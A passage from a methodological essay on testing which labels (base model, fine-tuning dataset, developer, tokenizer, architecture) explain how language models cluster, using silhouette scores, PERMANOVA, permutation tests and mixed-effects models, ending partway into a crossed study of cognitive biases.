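De Bodt and colleagues defend these pictures, which critics have compared to reading tea leaves and some want researchers to give up. They compare a projection to a microscope, which can reveal something nobody thought to look for. In their own work, such plots revealed a cluster of retracted papers in a large collection of abstracts. Plots can also reveal wrong labels, duplicates and processing errors, and they let readers examine the data for themselves. Clustering involves subjective choices too, and arguably distorts the data more, because it reduces each point to a group number.

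This defence is convincing for a first look at a collection of models, when an unexpected neighbour might point to an undocumented base model, a mislabelled download or a shared source of training data. It is less convincing when researchers also use the same plot as proof. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to find them. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to test any insight from a UMAP plot by experiment.

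For a map of models, the first check is easy. A researcher can count how many of each model's nearest neighbours are still its nearest neighbours after projection, and look up any surprising pair in the original distances. With 32 models there are only 496 distances, few enough to print as a coloured table without a projection. Qiao and colleagues also made such a table, and the blocks of short distances within families are visible there too.

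## Testing which label groups the models

Researchers can measure how well a label groups models from the full vectors or distances, without drawing a map. Take the twelve models from the opening example again, with two base models, two fine-tuning datasets and three seeds per pairing. Suppose that the base models belong to different families, so base and family are the same label, and that each model vector has only two entries. The three seeds of a pairing all give the same vector:

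| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Base B | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The base model sets the first coordinate and the dataset sets the second. Switching datasets moves any model by 2 units, and switching base models moves it by 6.

### Silhouettes, neighbours and clusters

The average silhouette score, which compares a model's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, is 0.81 for the base label and 0.14 for the dataset label. A model at (3, 1) is on average 1.2 units from the other models with the same base and 6.16 from those with the other base. For the dataset label, the two averages are 3.6 and 4.16.

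Nearest-neighbour purity is the share of a model's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the model. With k = 2, both labels score 100%, because each model's nearest neighbours are the other two seeds of its own pairing. With k = 5, the base label still scores 100%, but the dataset label scores 40%. This is below the 5/11 (45%) expected from randomly chosen neighbours, even though the dataset affects every model. To keep the other seeds from raising both scores, a researcher can exclude models from the same pairing when finding neighbours.

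Another approach is to let an algorithm group the models without seeing any labels, then check which label its groups match. The k-means algorithm divides points into k clusters so that the squared distances to the cluster centres are as small as possible. The adjusted Rand index measures the match:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs of models that are together in both groupings, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the number of pairs that are together in one grouping, averaged over the two groupings. A perfect match gives 1, and random groupings give 0 on average.

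With k = 2, k-means splits the twelve models by base, so the base label scores 1. For the dataset label, T is 12, E is 13.6 and M is 30, which gives a score of −0.10. Changing only the number of clusters can remove this difference. With k = 4, k-means finds the four pairings of base and dataset, and both labels score 0.42.

### PERMANOVA

Permutational multivariate analysis of variance, or PERMANOVA, splits the variation among models into a part between groups and a part within them. Anderson (2001) introduced it in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance* to test whether communities of species differ between experimental treatments. It needs only a table of distances, and any distance measure will do. For N models in g groups of n models each:

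- SS_T = the sum of squared distances over all pairs, divided by N
- SS_W = the sum of squared distances over pairs with the same label, divided by n
- SS_A = SS_T − SS_W

The effect size and the test statistic, called pseudo-F, are

R² = SS_A / SS_T

F = [SS_A / (g − 1)] / [SS_W / (N − g)]

In the example, the squared distances over all 66 pairs add up to 1,440, so SS_T is 120. With the base as the label, SS_W is 12 and SS_A is 108, so the base accounts for 90% of the variation (R²) and F is 90. With the dataset as the label, SS_W is 108 and SS_A is 12, so R² is 10% and F is only 1.1.

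Random labels also produce a positive R². Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) show in *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* that its average under random labelling is (g − 1)/(N − 1), where g is the number of groups and N is the number of samples. When they randomly divided 20 samples of gut bacteria into five groups, the groups typically accounted for about 21% of the variation. They suggest subtracting the chance value from R².

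For twelve models in two groups, the chance value is 1/11, or 9.1%. Subtracting it leaves 81% for the base label and less than 1% for the dataset label. The correction matters even more when the labels have different numbers of groups. In a collection of 32 models, a random label with six groups accounts for 16% of the variation on average, and one with two groups for 3%, so comparing the raw values would favour the label with more groups.

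PERMANOVA can also test both factors at once. Suppose the seeds scatter slightly around the same four points, with a total squared distance of 4. The one-factor test for the dataset counts the differences between base models as noise, so F is 12/(112/10), or 1.07. The two-factor test removes those differences from the noise, leaving only the scatter between seeds, with 8 degrees of freedom. F then rises to 12/(4/8), or 24.

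### A low score does not mean no effect

Now subtract each base model's own position, (3, 0) or (−3, 0), from its fine-tuned versions, as Delta Activations does. Six models land on (0, 1) and six on (0, −1), and the ranking reverses:

| Measure | Base, before | Dataset, before | Base, after | Dataset, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.81 | 0.14 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| Purity, five neighbours | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
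| Adjusted Rand index, two clusters | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| PERMANOVA R² | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The models and their training are the same in both cases, but the scores before subtraction describe how the models' full vectors differ, and the scores after subtraction describe how fine-tuning changed them. After subtraction, the base label's silhouette falls below zero, although no base effect is left. This is because three of the five other models in a model's own base group were trained on the other dataset, compared with three of the six in the other base group, so the other base group is slightly closer on average.

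These scores therefore show whether the base model or the dataset causes more variation for one choice of vector. If the probe prompts had tripled the dataset's effect without changing the base model's, the two labels would have tied on every measure.

To check whether the dataset has a consistent effect despite a low score, the researcher can compare models with the same base. For each base, the researcher subtracts the average vector for dataset 2 from the average vector for dataset 1. The result is (0, 2) for both bases, so changing the dataset has the same effect on each. If the two differences pointed in opposite directions, the dataset would affect each base but have no shared effect.

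### Which labels to shuffle

A permutation test estimates how often random labels would group the models as well as the true labels do. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of all labellings, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

Twelve models can be split into two groups of six in 462 ways. For the base label, only the true split gives an F of 90 or more, so p is 1/462, or 0.002. For the dataset label, 263 of the 462 splits give an F at least as high as the true split does in the one-factor test, so p is 0.57. From this second result, a researcher might conclude that the dataset has no effect.

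The p-value is so high, at 0.57, because free shuffling usually puts more models from base A in one group than in the other, and even a small imbalance of this kind produces a large difference between groups. Anderson and ter Braak (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Multi-Factorial Analysis of Variance*, recommend shuffling one factor's labels only within the levels of the other. Here, this means shuffling the dataset labels among the six models with base A, and separately among the six with base B. Of the 200 distinct ways to do this, only the true one separates the datasets completely, so the p-value falls to 0.005.

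Subtracting each base's average and then shuffling freely also works, and gives a p-value of 1/462 in this example. This test is approximate, but in Anderson and ter Braak's simulations of crossed designs it detected real effects more often than shuffling within blocks, with no significant increase in false positives.

An interaction between base model and dataset has no exact test based on F, because shuffling within both leaves nothing to rearrange. The usual approximate test subtracts both main effects and shuffles the residuals.

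Researchers can also use a permutation test with a silhouette score, provided the labels do not come from the same data. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 test tasks mainly by which of 18 language models failed them, with a small contribution from each task's meaning. The silhouette score was 0.14. Saban then kept the clusters fixed and shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times. The average score after shuffling was −0.085, and no shuffle reached 0.14.

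This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm fitted the clusters to the original results. Clusters found in pure noise would also fit that noise better than a shuffled version of it. Rerunning the clustering after each shuffle would have been a fairer test, but Saban did not do this because of the computation required. Labels such as base model and dataset avoid this problem because the researcher knows them in advance.

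With thousands of answers, a test can give a small p-value for a difference far too small to form visible groups. In Suresh's larger repeat of the persona experiment, for example, the effect of socioeconomic status was significant, but the silhouette score was −0.0025.

### How many independent models?

The p-value of 0.002 for the base label shows that the fine-tuned versions of A differ from those of B. The experiment has only one base model from each family, so this result does not establish a difference between the families. Six fine-tuned versions of one Llama model share nearly all of their training history, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence about Llama models in general.

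In the terms of Anderson and ter Braak, the test must shuffle exchangeable units, meaning units that would be interchangeable if the label had no effect. For a claim about families, the unit is the base model, and all its fine-tuned versions must move together. With one base per family, there is only one way to split the units, and p is always 1. Two bases per family give four units, which split two and two in only three ways:

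| Base models per family | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

With two families, an exact test needs at least four base models per family to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Adding seeds or fine-tuning datasets would not change this minimum.

Manage and colleagues measured how often the test gives false positives if a researcher ignores this problem. They took 250 samples of gut bacteria, including repeated samples from many of the people, and randomly gave each person one of two labels. Because the labels were random, a test at the 0.05 level should have found an effect about 5% of the time. Shuffling labels among individual samples gave a false positive 74% of the time, while shuffling them among whole people gave one 5.4% of the time. If people correspond to base models and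 samples to fine-tuned versions, shuffling among individual samples is the procedure that gives a p-value of 0.002 in the twelve-model example.

They also tested a label that could vary between samples from the same person, just as the fine-tuning dataset can vary within a model family in a crossed design. Shuffling the labels freely gave false positives in 30% of runs, while shuffling them only within each person gave 4.2%. Adding the person to the model formula did not always help. When the person came after the label, nearly every run produced a false positive, because PERMANOVA had already attributed differences between people to the label.

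The same distinction applies to claims about a dataset. Shuffling seeds within each base tests whether the dataset affects these two base models. A test of whether it affects base models in general has only one difference per base to work with. A sign-flip test can be used here, and it tries every combination of signs for those differences. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the smallest possible two-sided p-value for such a test with F pairs as 2/2^F. With two base models, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5, and getting below 0.05 requires at least six.

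Other kinds of repeated measurement cause the same problem. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reported effect sizes instead of p-values because treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent drove the p-values far below 0.05. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one unit and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that unit. Rane's intervals follow the same reasoning, since they came from resampling whole datasets instead of single adapters.

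Restricting the shuffle to models within the same family can change a study's conclusion. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used 21 base models from five families to test whether models that represent different languages in similar ways also do better in other languages after fine-tuning on English. For a similarity measure based on individual neurons, the p-value was 0.0001 when they shuffled across all models, but 0.405 when they shuffled only within families. For another measure, based on neighbouring tokens, the p-value was still 0.014 within families.

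The neuron measure's apparent success thus came mostly from differences between families, which also differ in architecture and training data. But the p-value of 0.405 does not rule out a relationship within families, because each family has only a few models, and one has a single model, which shuffling within families leaves in place.

The number of random shuffles also limits the p-value, which cannot fall below 1/(B + 1) with B shuffles. Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles for one of their tests of shared weights, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.01. More shuffles lower this limit, but lowering the limit in the table requires more independent units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) deals with small numbers of rearrangements by setting a minimum effect size in advance and using the permutation test only as supporting evidence. This seems sensible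 for most experiments with a handful of base models.

### When spread looks like position

PERMANOVA is meant to detect groups with different centres, but Anderson warned that it can also respond to groups with different spreads. In the earlier example of decoding settings, the two families' answers have the same average but variances of 1 and 9. If the collection contains nine models from the tight family and three from the loose one, the numerator of F is 7 on average and the denominator is 2.6. The families will tend to look different even though they share a centre, because the centre of the small, loose group is very uncertain.

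With six models from each family, the numerator and the denominator both average 5, so equal group sizes remove most of the problem, although they don't make the test exact. For this reason, the archaeological study *Exploring the utility of unretouched lithic flakes as markers of cultural change* randomly discarded stone flakes from the larger group before each comparison. A crossed design with the same number of seeds per pairing starts with equal groups, but a collection of public models usually doesn't.

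A companion test called PERMDISP checks whether the spreads differ. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared a model's activations for three groups of symptoms and interpreted PERMANOVA only at layers where PERMDISP found no significant difference. This is a useful precaution, but with a sample as small as twelve models, PERMDISP could easily miss a real difference in spread. Another option is the *Wd∗-test*, a variant of PERMANOVA that allows for unequal spreads.

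A difference in spread may also be a finding in itself. If one base model's fine-tuned versions vary much more than another's, the first base model may be more sensitive to its training data. PERMANOVA alone can't distinguish a difference in spread from a shift in the average.

### Mixed-effects models

When the outcome is a single number, such as how often a language model refuses requests, a mixed-effects model can represent the dependence between related language models directly. Like the earlier formula for activation vectors, it splits the number into a constant, the effects of base model and dataset, their interaction, and noise between training runs. If each language model answers many questions, the researcher adds a term for each question.

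The researcher treats each effect as fixed or random. A fixed effect applies to the particular levels in the experiment, such as these two datasets. For a random effect, the researcher treats the levels as a sample from a larger population, such as all the base models they might have used, and estimates how much the effect varies across that population.

This makes it possible to calculate what extra seeds are worth. Suppose that two datasets are tested on m base models with k seeds each, and that the interaction has variance σ_I² and training runs have variance σ_r². The variance of the estimated difference between the datasets is

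(2/m) (σ_I² + σ_r²/k)

Suppose σ_I² is 4 and σ_r² is 3. Two base models with three seeds each give a variance of 5. Using 30 seeds per base model lowers the variance only to 4.1, whereas using 20 base models with three seeds each lowers it to 0.5. Both larger experiments train 120 models, but the one with more base models is about eight times as informative about base models in general.

Existing studies differ in what they treat as random. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which analyses accuracy on multilingual test questions, gives each model family a random starting level and a random slope for model size, because results within a family are correlated. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalise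 to a population of models. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the researcher wants to generalise beyond the models studied.

Choosing the wrong random effects can change the result of a mixed-effects model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that such a model can change which claims about the ranking of six language models are supported, but only if its random effects are correct. The paper gives its own first attempt as a cautionary example.

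Mixed-effects models also cannot make up for having too few base models. Two bases provide almost no information about how much bases vary, so an estimate of that variance would depend mostly on the statistical model's assumptions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few independent models to treat their results as a description of those models. For the twelve-model experiment, that would mean reporting the dataset's effect separately for base A and base B, with the variation between seeds for each.

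## Why a family cluster among public models does not name its cause

A family grouping can pass all of these tests without showing what causes it. Suppose every Llama model in a collection uses Meta's tokenizer and every Qwen model uses Alibaba's. Labelling the models by tokenizer then gives the same plot, silhouette score, R² and p-value as labelling them by family, so no analysis of those models alone can separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the family.

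### Components that change together

Besides a tokenizer, models in a family tend to share post-training data (the examples that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) and a period of release. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 tokenizers by comparing the released models, because those models also differ in architecture, training data and length of training.

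Model families from different developers sometimes share components or training data. Meta's OPT models use the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-2, and DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen models on output from DeepSeek-R1. Such sharing makes families look more alike, so a weak family cluster doesn't show that a developer's choices have little effect.

Outsiders may not know about links between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and in 99.87% of those cases they chose the same wrong answer. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, and grouping models by company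 would separate them.

When components overlap only partly, researchers can try to separate their effects with a regression. Kim and colleagues did this with a second collection, of 349 open models. The average pair of models gave the same answer on 42.3% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 12.7% by chance. With accuracy, size and model generation held fixed, sharing a company raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 7.6.

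These estimates don't isolate either factor. The collection includes models that individuals fine-tuned from released ones, so two models with the same architecture may also share weights and pretraining data. The regression also treats 60,726 pairs as independent, although they come from only 349 models, so the reported standard errors are too small.

Accuracy can affect how much two models agree more than sharing a company does. Among the 71 models, sharing a company added only 2.2 points to agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more than two average models did. Newer models tend to be more accurate, so this fits the convergence over release dates that Qiao and colleagues found.

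### Clusters by developer and by base model

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a blank and five options for filling it. On 14 scales, one end stood for a defined fault, such as deferring too much to authority. For each of these scales, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that had complete data, then used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and here it was 0.527, with a p-value of 0.000006. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest fault score on 13 scales, and Meta had the highest on ten.

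The p-value overstates the evidence because it treats the 14 rankings as independent. Five of the scales measure forms of sycophancy (deferring to or flattering the user), and two measure the same fault with the scale reversed. All the rankings also come from the same few models, about three per developer. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely accounts for Meta's position. Without it, Meta moves from last to third on false balance, the fault of treating two sides as equal when the evidence favors one. On that scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored better than every Anthropic model.

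Bosnjakovic reports these problems and doesn't claim that the developer is the main source of variation. The spread between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the spread among models from the same developer, depending on the scale.

On three scales without a right answer, such as attitudes to economic inequality, W was 0.289, with a p-value of 0.48. Bosnjakovic concludes that developers have no consistent order on contested topics. Three rankings are too few to support that conclusion, because even a W of 0.527 would have given a p-value of about 0.18.

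A developer's average fault score also depends partly on how recent its sampled models are, since the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons across four major version changes. Bosnjakovic considers the effects of developer and release period separable, because Anthropic's oldest model deferred less to authority than most other developers' newest models. But Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the study can't separate the components behind the developer effect.

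The developer label predicted similarity less well in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The study gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Three developers had two models each. The two Claude models had the most similar profiles of any pair, and the two GPT-5.4 models were fairly close, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were clearly apart. The two Gemini models also differed in how often they gave no usable answer (16.8% and 1.9% of items).

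The repeats show that each profile is stable. A classifier trained on the other runs identified the right model about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. But the repeats don't add more developers, and three pairs can't establish a general rule. Shao and colleagues also left the temperature at each provider's default, which could make models from one provider look more alike.

In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases and analysed 7,082 texts. They scored each model by how far its texts lay from those of the other models, using one minus the average cosine similarity. Five product lines, such as Claude and Gemma, had two models each. The spread of the scores was 0.0069 within lines and 0.0146 between them, a ratio of 0.47.

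The interval around that ratio is narrow, from 0.435 to 0.502, because the researchers resampled runs rather than product lines. They acknowledge that five pairs are weak evidence for a family effect.

Two models with similar scores may not cluster together, because they can be equally far from the rest and still be far from each other. Similar scores within a line therefore don't establish that its two models wrote similar texts. The score also depends on which other models are in the collection. GPT-4o was usually the most distant model in an earlier panel of three, but it was the third most distant of the 16.

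Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, compared far more models. They used public leaderboard results to give each of 4,479 open models six scores, based on which questions it answered correctly. Each score gives more weight to a certain kind of question, such as hard questions or ones that strong models unexpectedly get wrong. On a t-SNE plot of these scores, models with the same reported base model tend to lie together, and several of these groups are clearly separate.

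A second plot shows only models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and these separate by the method of further training. This plot is more informative about causes because its models share a base, so architecture, tokenizer and pretraining corpus can't explain the groups. The groups probably come from something in the later training.

The method need not be the cause of the grouping, however, because someone who uploads ten models may have used one method, one dataset and one set of training settings for all of them. Kim and colleagues took at most five models from any one fine-tuner, to keep one person from dominating their collection. Peng and colleagues also judged the separation by looking at the picture, so its size is unknown. All six scores come from the same right and wrong answers, so some of the groups may simply contain models of similar accuracy.

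### Changing one component at a time

To find out what a family label stands for, researchers can train models that differ in a single component. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion weights, each with a different existing tokenizer but the same architecture, initial weights and mix of training data. They then measured the models' accuracy on easy questions and how much it fell when they altered the text, for instance with typing errors or unusual characters.

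Models with two unconventional tokenizers, one of which works on single bytes, were much more robust than models with standard ones. Part of a family's behaviour on messy text could therefore come from its tokenizer. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the tokenizer, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, and a token covers more text in some tokenizers than in others. The byte-level model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471 gigabytes.

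#### Architecture with the data held fixed

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) isolated the effect of architecture in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They compared the Transformer, which most current language models use, with Mamba and RWKV. A Transformer can access every earlier token in its input, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of those tokens. They trained six models of each kind, using the same tokenizer and the same texts in the same order, and saved 73 checkpoints of each.

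The outcome was the log-probability each checkpoint assigned to individual words in ordinary sentences. From the 80th training step onwards, these values correlated at 0.93 or more between any two of the models, whatever their architecture. In all three architectures, predictions first followed how common each word is, and then increasingly followed which words tend to come after one another.

Michaelov and colleagues also found these phases in older Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, across two pretraining corpora. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities: a word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. This share peaked early in training, when the models' predictions mostly followed word frequency, and later fell much closer to half for the largest models.

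Much of the 0.93 correlation reflects what every language model learns, so it does not show that architecture hardly matters. Any trained model, for example, assigns a higher probability to "the" than to "walrus". Double centring would remove this shared part, and the remainder could still separate the architectures. Checking this would require comparing the correlations within each architecture with those between architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, at 130 to 169 million weights, and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

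#### Pretraining data against architecture

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied both factors, along with several others, and used more than 6,000 checkpoints. Their outcome was the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text: the lower the probability it gives to the correct words, the higher the loss. They plotted each model's loss on one set of texts against its loss on another. As training goes on, the points follow a curve:

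L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. The curve relates improvement on one kind of text to improvement on another. If the researchers change one component and the new models fall on the old curve, the change has not affected this relationship.

Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially, and removing duplicates from a corpus moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama's Transformer architecture with Mamba. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference.

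A direct comparison of six models gives a sense of the sizes involved. All have about 420 million weights and trained on about 8 billion tokens. The numbers are average losses on five benchmarks:

| Pretraining corpus | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Each architecture was trained on all three corpora, so the variation among the six numbers can be split as in PERMANOVA. The corpus accounts for about 98% of the variation, the architecture for less than 1%, and their interaction for about 1%. Much of the corpus effect comes from MMLU, a single benchmark of academic knowledge, but the corpus still accounts for 89% of the variation when MMLU is excluded.

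These shares depend on the choice of corpora. Most of the variation comes from the gap between FineWeb-Edu and the other two corpora, The Pile and C4. The loss differs between those two by only 0.05 for Mamba and 0.10 for Llama, less than the 0.16 difference between the two architectures on FineWeb-Edu. If two developers use similar web text, their corpora may differ too little for this result to apply.

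Models with the same average loss can also behave differently. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on new text from that corpus, but their losses on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are 5.27 and 5.73. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike. They also lacked the compute to train every combination of corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Some released models departed from the expected curves, possibly because their input and output layers share weights differently.

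#### An earlier result from image networks

Research on image recognition gave architecture a larger role. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort the same small images into ten classes. They varied the architecture, size, optimiser and other settings, and recorded 151,407 checkpoints. Each checkpoint's vector was the list of probabilities it gave to every class for every image. For two checkpoints with probabilities p and q, the distance over N images was

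d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

where n runs over the images and c over the classes. The distance is zero if the two checkpoints give identical probabilities.

Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in these distances, so very different networks learned in broadly similar ways. Their training paths still differed, mainly by architecture and then by optimiser. Mao and colleagues compared networks at equal stages of progress, so differences in training speed can't explain the result.

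The architectures differed more on images the networks had not trained on, where networks of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. Part of this difference may reflect ability, since median error on those images ranged from 9.6% for the best architecture to 39.7% for the worst.

#### Size

Size seems to affect a model's learning speed more than what it learns along the way. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one, but faster. This would help explain why Pythia models of different sizes had such similar next tokens in *TokenPrint*.

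Finished models of different sizes can still lie apart on a map because the larger one is further along the path. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further away from simple word frequencies. Size also does not always affect a given score in the same direction. In the psychotherapy study, the smaller Claude and Mistral models were further from the other models than the larger versions were, while for Gemma and DeepSeek the larger versions were further away.

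### Data or architecture?

The best case that "family" mostly means pretraining data starts with Mamba and Llama, whose architectures differ far more than those of most public families, nearly all of which are Transformer variants. If replacing one with the other barely changes how performance carries over between texts, the smaller differences between Llama and Qwen should matter even less. Michaelov and colleagues also found that three architectures trained on the same texts predicted very similar word probabilities. An explanation based on training data would also fit PhyloLM's tree, in which models from three families trained on Common Crawl were mixed together.

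The best argument for the importance of architecture is that these outcomes are too coarse to show its effect. Two models that make different mistakes can have almost the same average loss or overall correlation, whereas a model vector records their individual answers. When Mao and colleagues compared networks image by image, architecture distinguished them most. The tokenizer, which is broadly part of a model's design, also affected which altered questions a model could answer.

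But every network in that image experiment trained on the same images, so the networks could not have clustered by training data. Their architectures also differed in basic ways, such as whether the network treats neighbouring pixels as related, and Llama and Qwen have no comparable difference. The result shows that a large difference in architecture can have a recognisable effect, but not how that effect compares with the effect of a different corpus.

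The evidence favours pretraining data as the explanation for average performance on new texts. It is still unclear whether data or architecture better explains the pattern of answers to individual prompts, because none of these experiments varied the two separately and compared their effects on that pattern. The experiments also covered only pretraining, whereas most of the chat models in the developer studies have had extensive post-training. The groups within Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest that post-training can separate models even when everything before it is the same.

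## An experiment that crosses base models with instruction datasets

To show that a factor causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change that factor while holding the others fixed. If a base model behaves differently after fine-tuning on dataset 1 than on dataset 2, the data may be the cause. But training runs on the same data with different random seeds also produce slightly different models, so the difference between datasets has to be larger than the usual difference between seeds.

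A crossed design makes this comparison for base models and datasets together, because every base model is fine-tuned on every dataset. With two of each, the results come down to four averages, one per pairing:

- The base effect is the difference between the two base models, averaged over the datasets.
- The dataset effect is the difference between the two datasets, averaged over the base models.
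- The interaction is the change that switching datasets makes in one base model, minus the change it makes in the other.

Itzhak and colleagues crossed two base models with two instruction datasets to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The datasets were Tulu-2, a curated set of multi-turn conversations, and Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each pairing with three seeds, which gave twelve models. They concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. The data favour this conclusion, but less strongly than the researchers suggest.

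### How to score a bias

Itzhak and colleagues took 30 of their 32 bias tests from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024). Each test presents the model with two versions of a question, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias.

Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. The model plays a manager who must decide how much testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. The neutral version simply asks for the allocation. The other version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Both offer the same options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If a₁ is the neutral answer and a₂ is the answer after the anchor, the score is

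m = k (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the expected direction positive. A model that chooses 40% without the anchor and 60% with it scores 0.33. Because the score is relative, a shift from 0% to 10% counts as 1, the same as a shift from 0% to 100%. A few very low answers can therefore affect the average a lot.

Each bias has 1,000 tests, five for each of 200 management scenarios. Itzhak and colleagues averaged the test scores in two ways, giving each model two vectors. The first has 32 entries, one per bias. The second has 6,000 entries, one for each scenario of the 30 biases from Malberg and colleagues.

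The two remaining biases are the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over more valuable uncertain ones, and belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Itzhak and colleagues added them because the released fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 had scores with opposite signs. On belief bias, for example, OLMo scored −0.32 and Flan-T5 scored 0.50.

### The clusters

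Silhouette scores were higher for base model than for dataset with both kinds of vector:

| Label | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104* | 0.066* |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034* |
| Two k-means clusters | 0.104* | 0.052* |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

An asterisk marks a score that beat at least 95 of 100 random shufflings of the labels. With the longer vectors, the dataset label also passes this test, so the instruction data had a detectable effect. The shufflings ignored the crossed structure, which makes the weaker factor harder to detect.

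On the PCA plot of the scenario scores, the first component separates the base models almost completely, and the k-means clusters match the base models with two exceptions. The second component partly separates the datasets among the OLMo models, but not among the T5 models. On the plot of the 32 bias scores, the first two components explain 29.6% and 18.3% of the variance, and the base models separate only along a diagonal between the two components. Both plots also include the two released models, OLMo-SFT and Flan-T5, and the silhouette scores seem to include them too.

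All the silhouette scores are low. With the 32 bias scores, the average distance is 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, a gap of about 12%. When the models are grouped by instruction dataset instead, the gap is about 4%.

Itzhak and colleagues treat the base label's better scores than k-means on some measures as a sign of a strong effect. One of those measures, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. For two clusters, k-means searches for the split that maximises this index. If both used the same vectors, the base label could score higher (2.75 against 2.53) only because the reported k-means run had settled on a poorer split. In that case, the higher score is not evidence of a strong base effect.

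### Different biases, different sources

The published scores for each pairing show that no single factor explains all 32 biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

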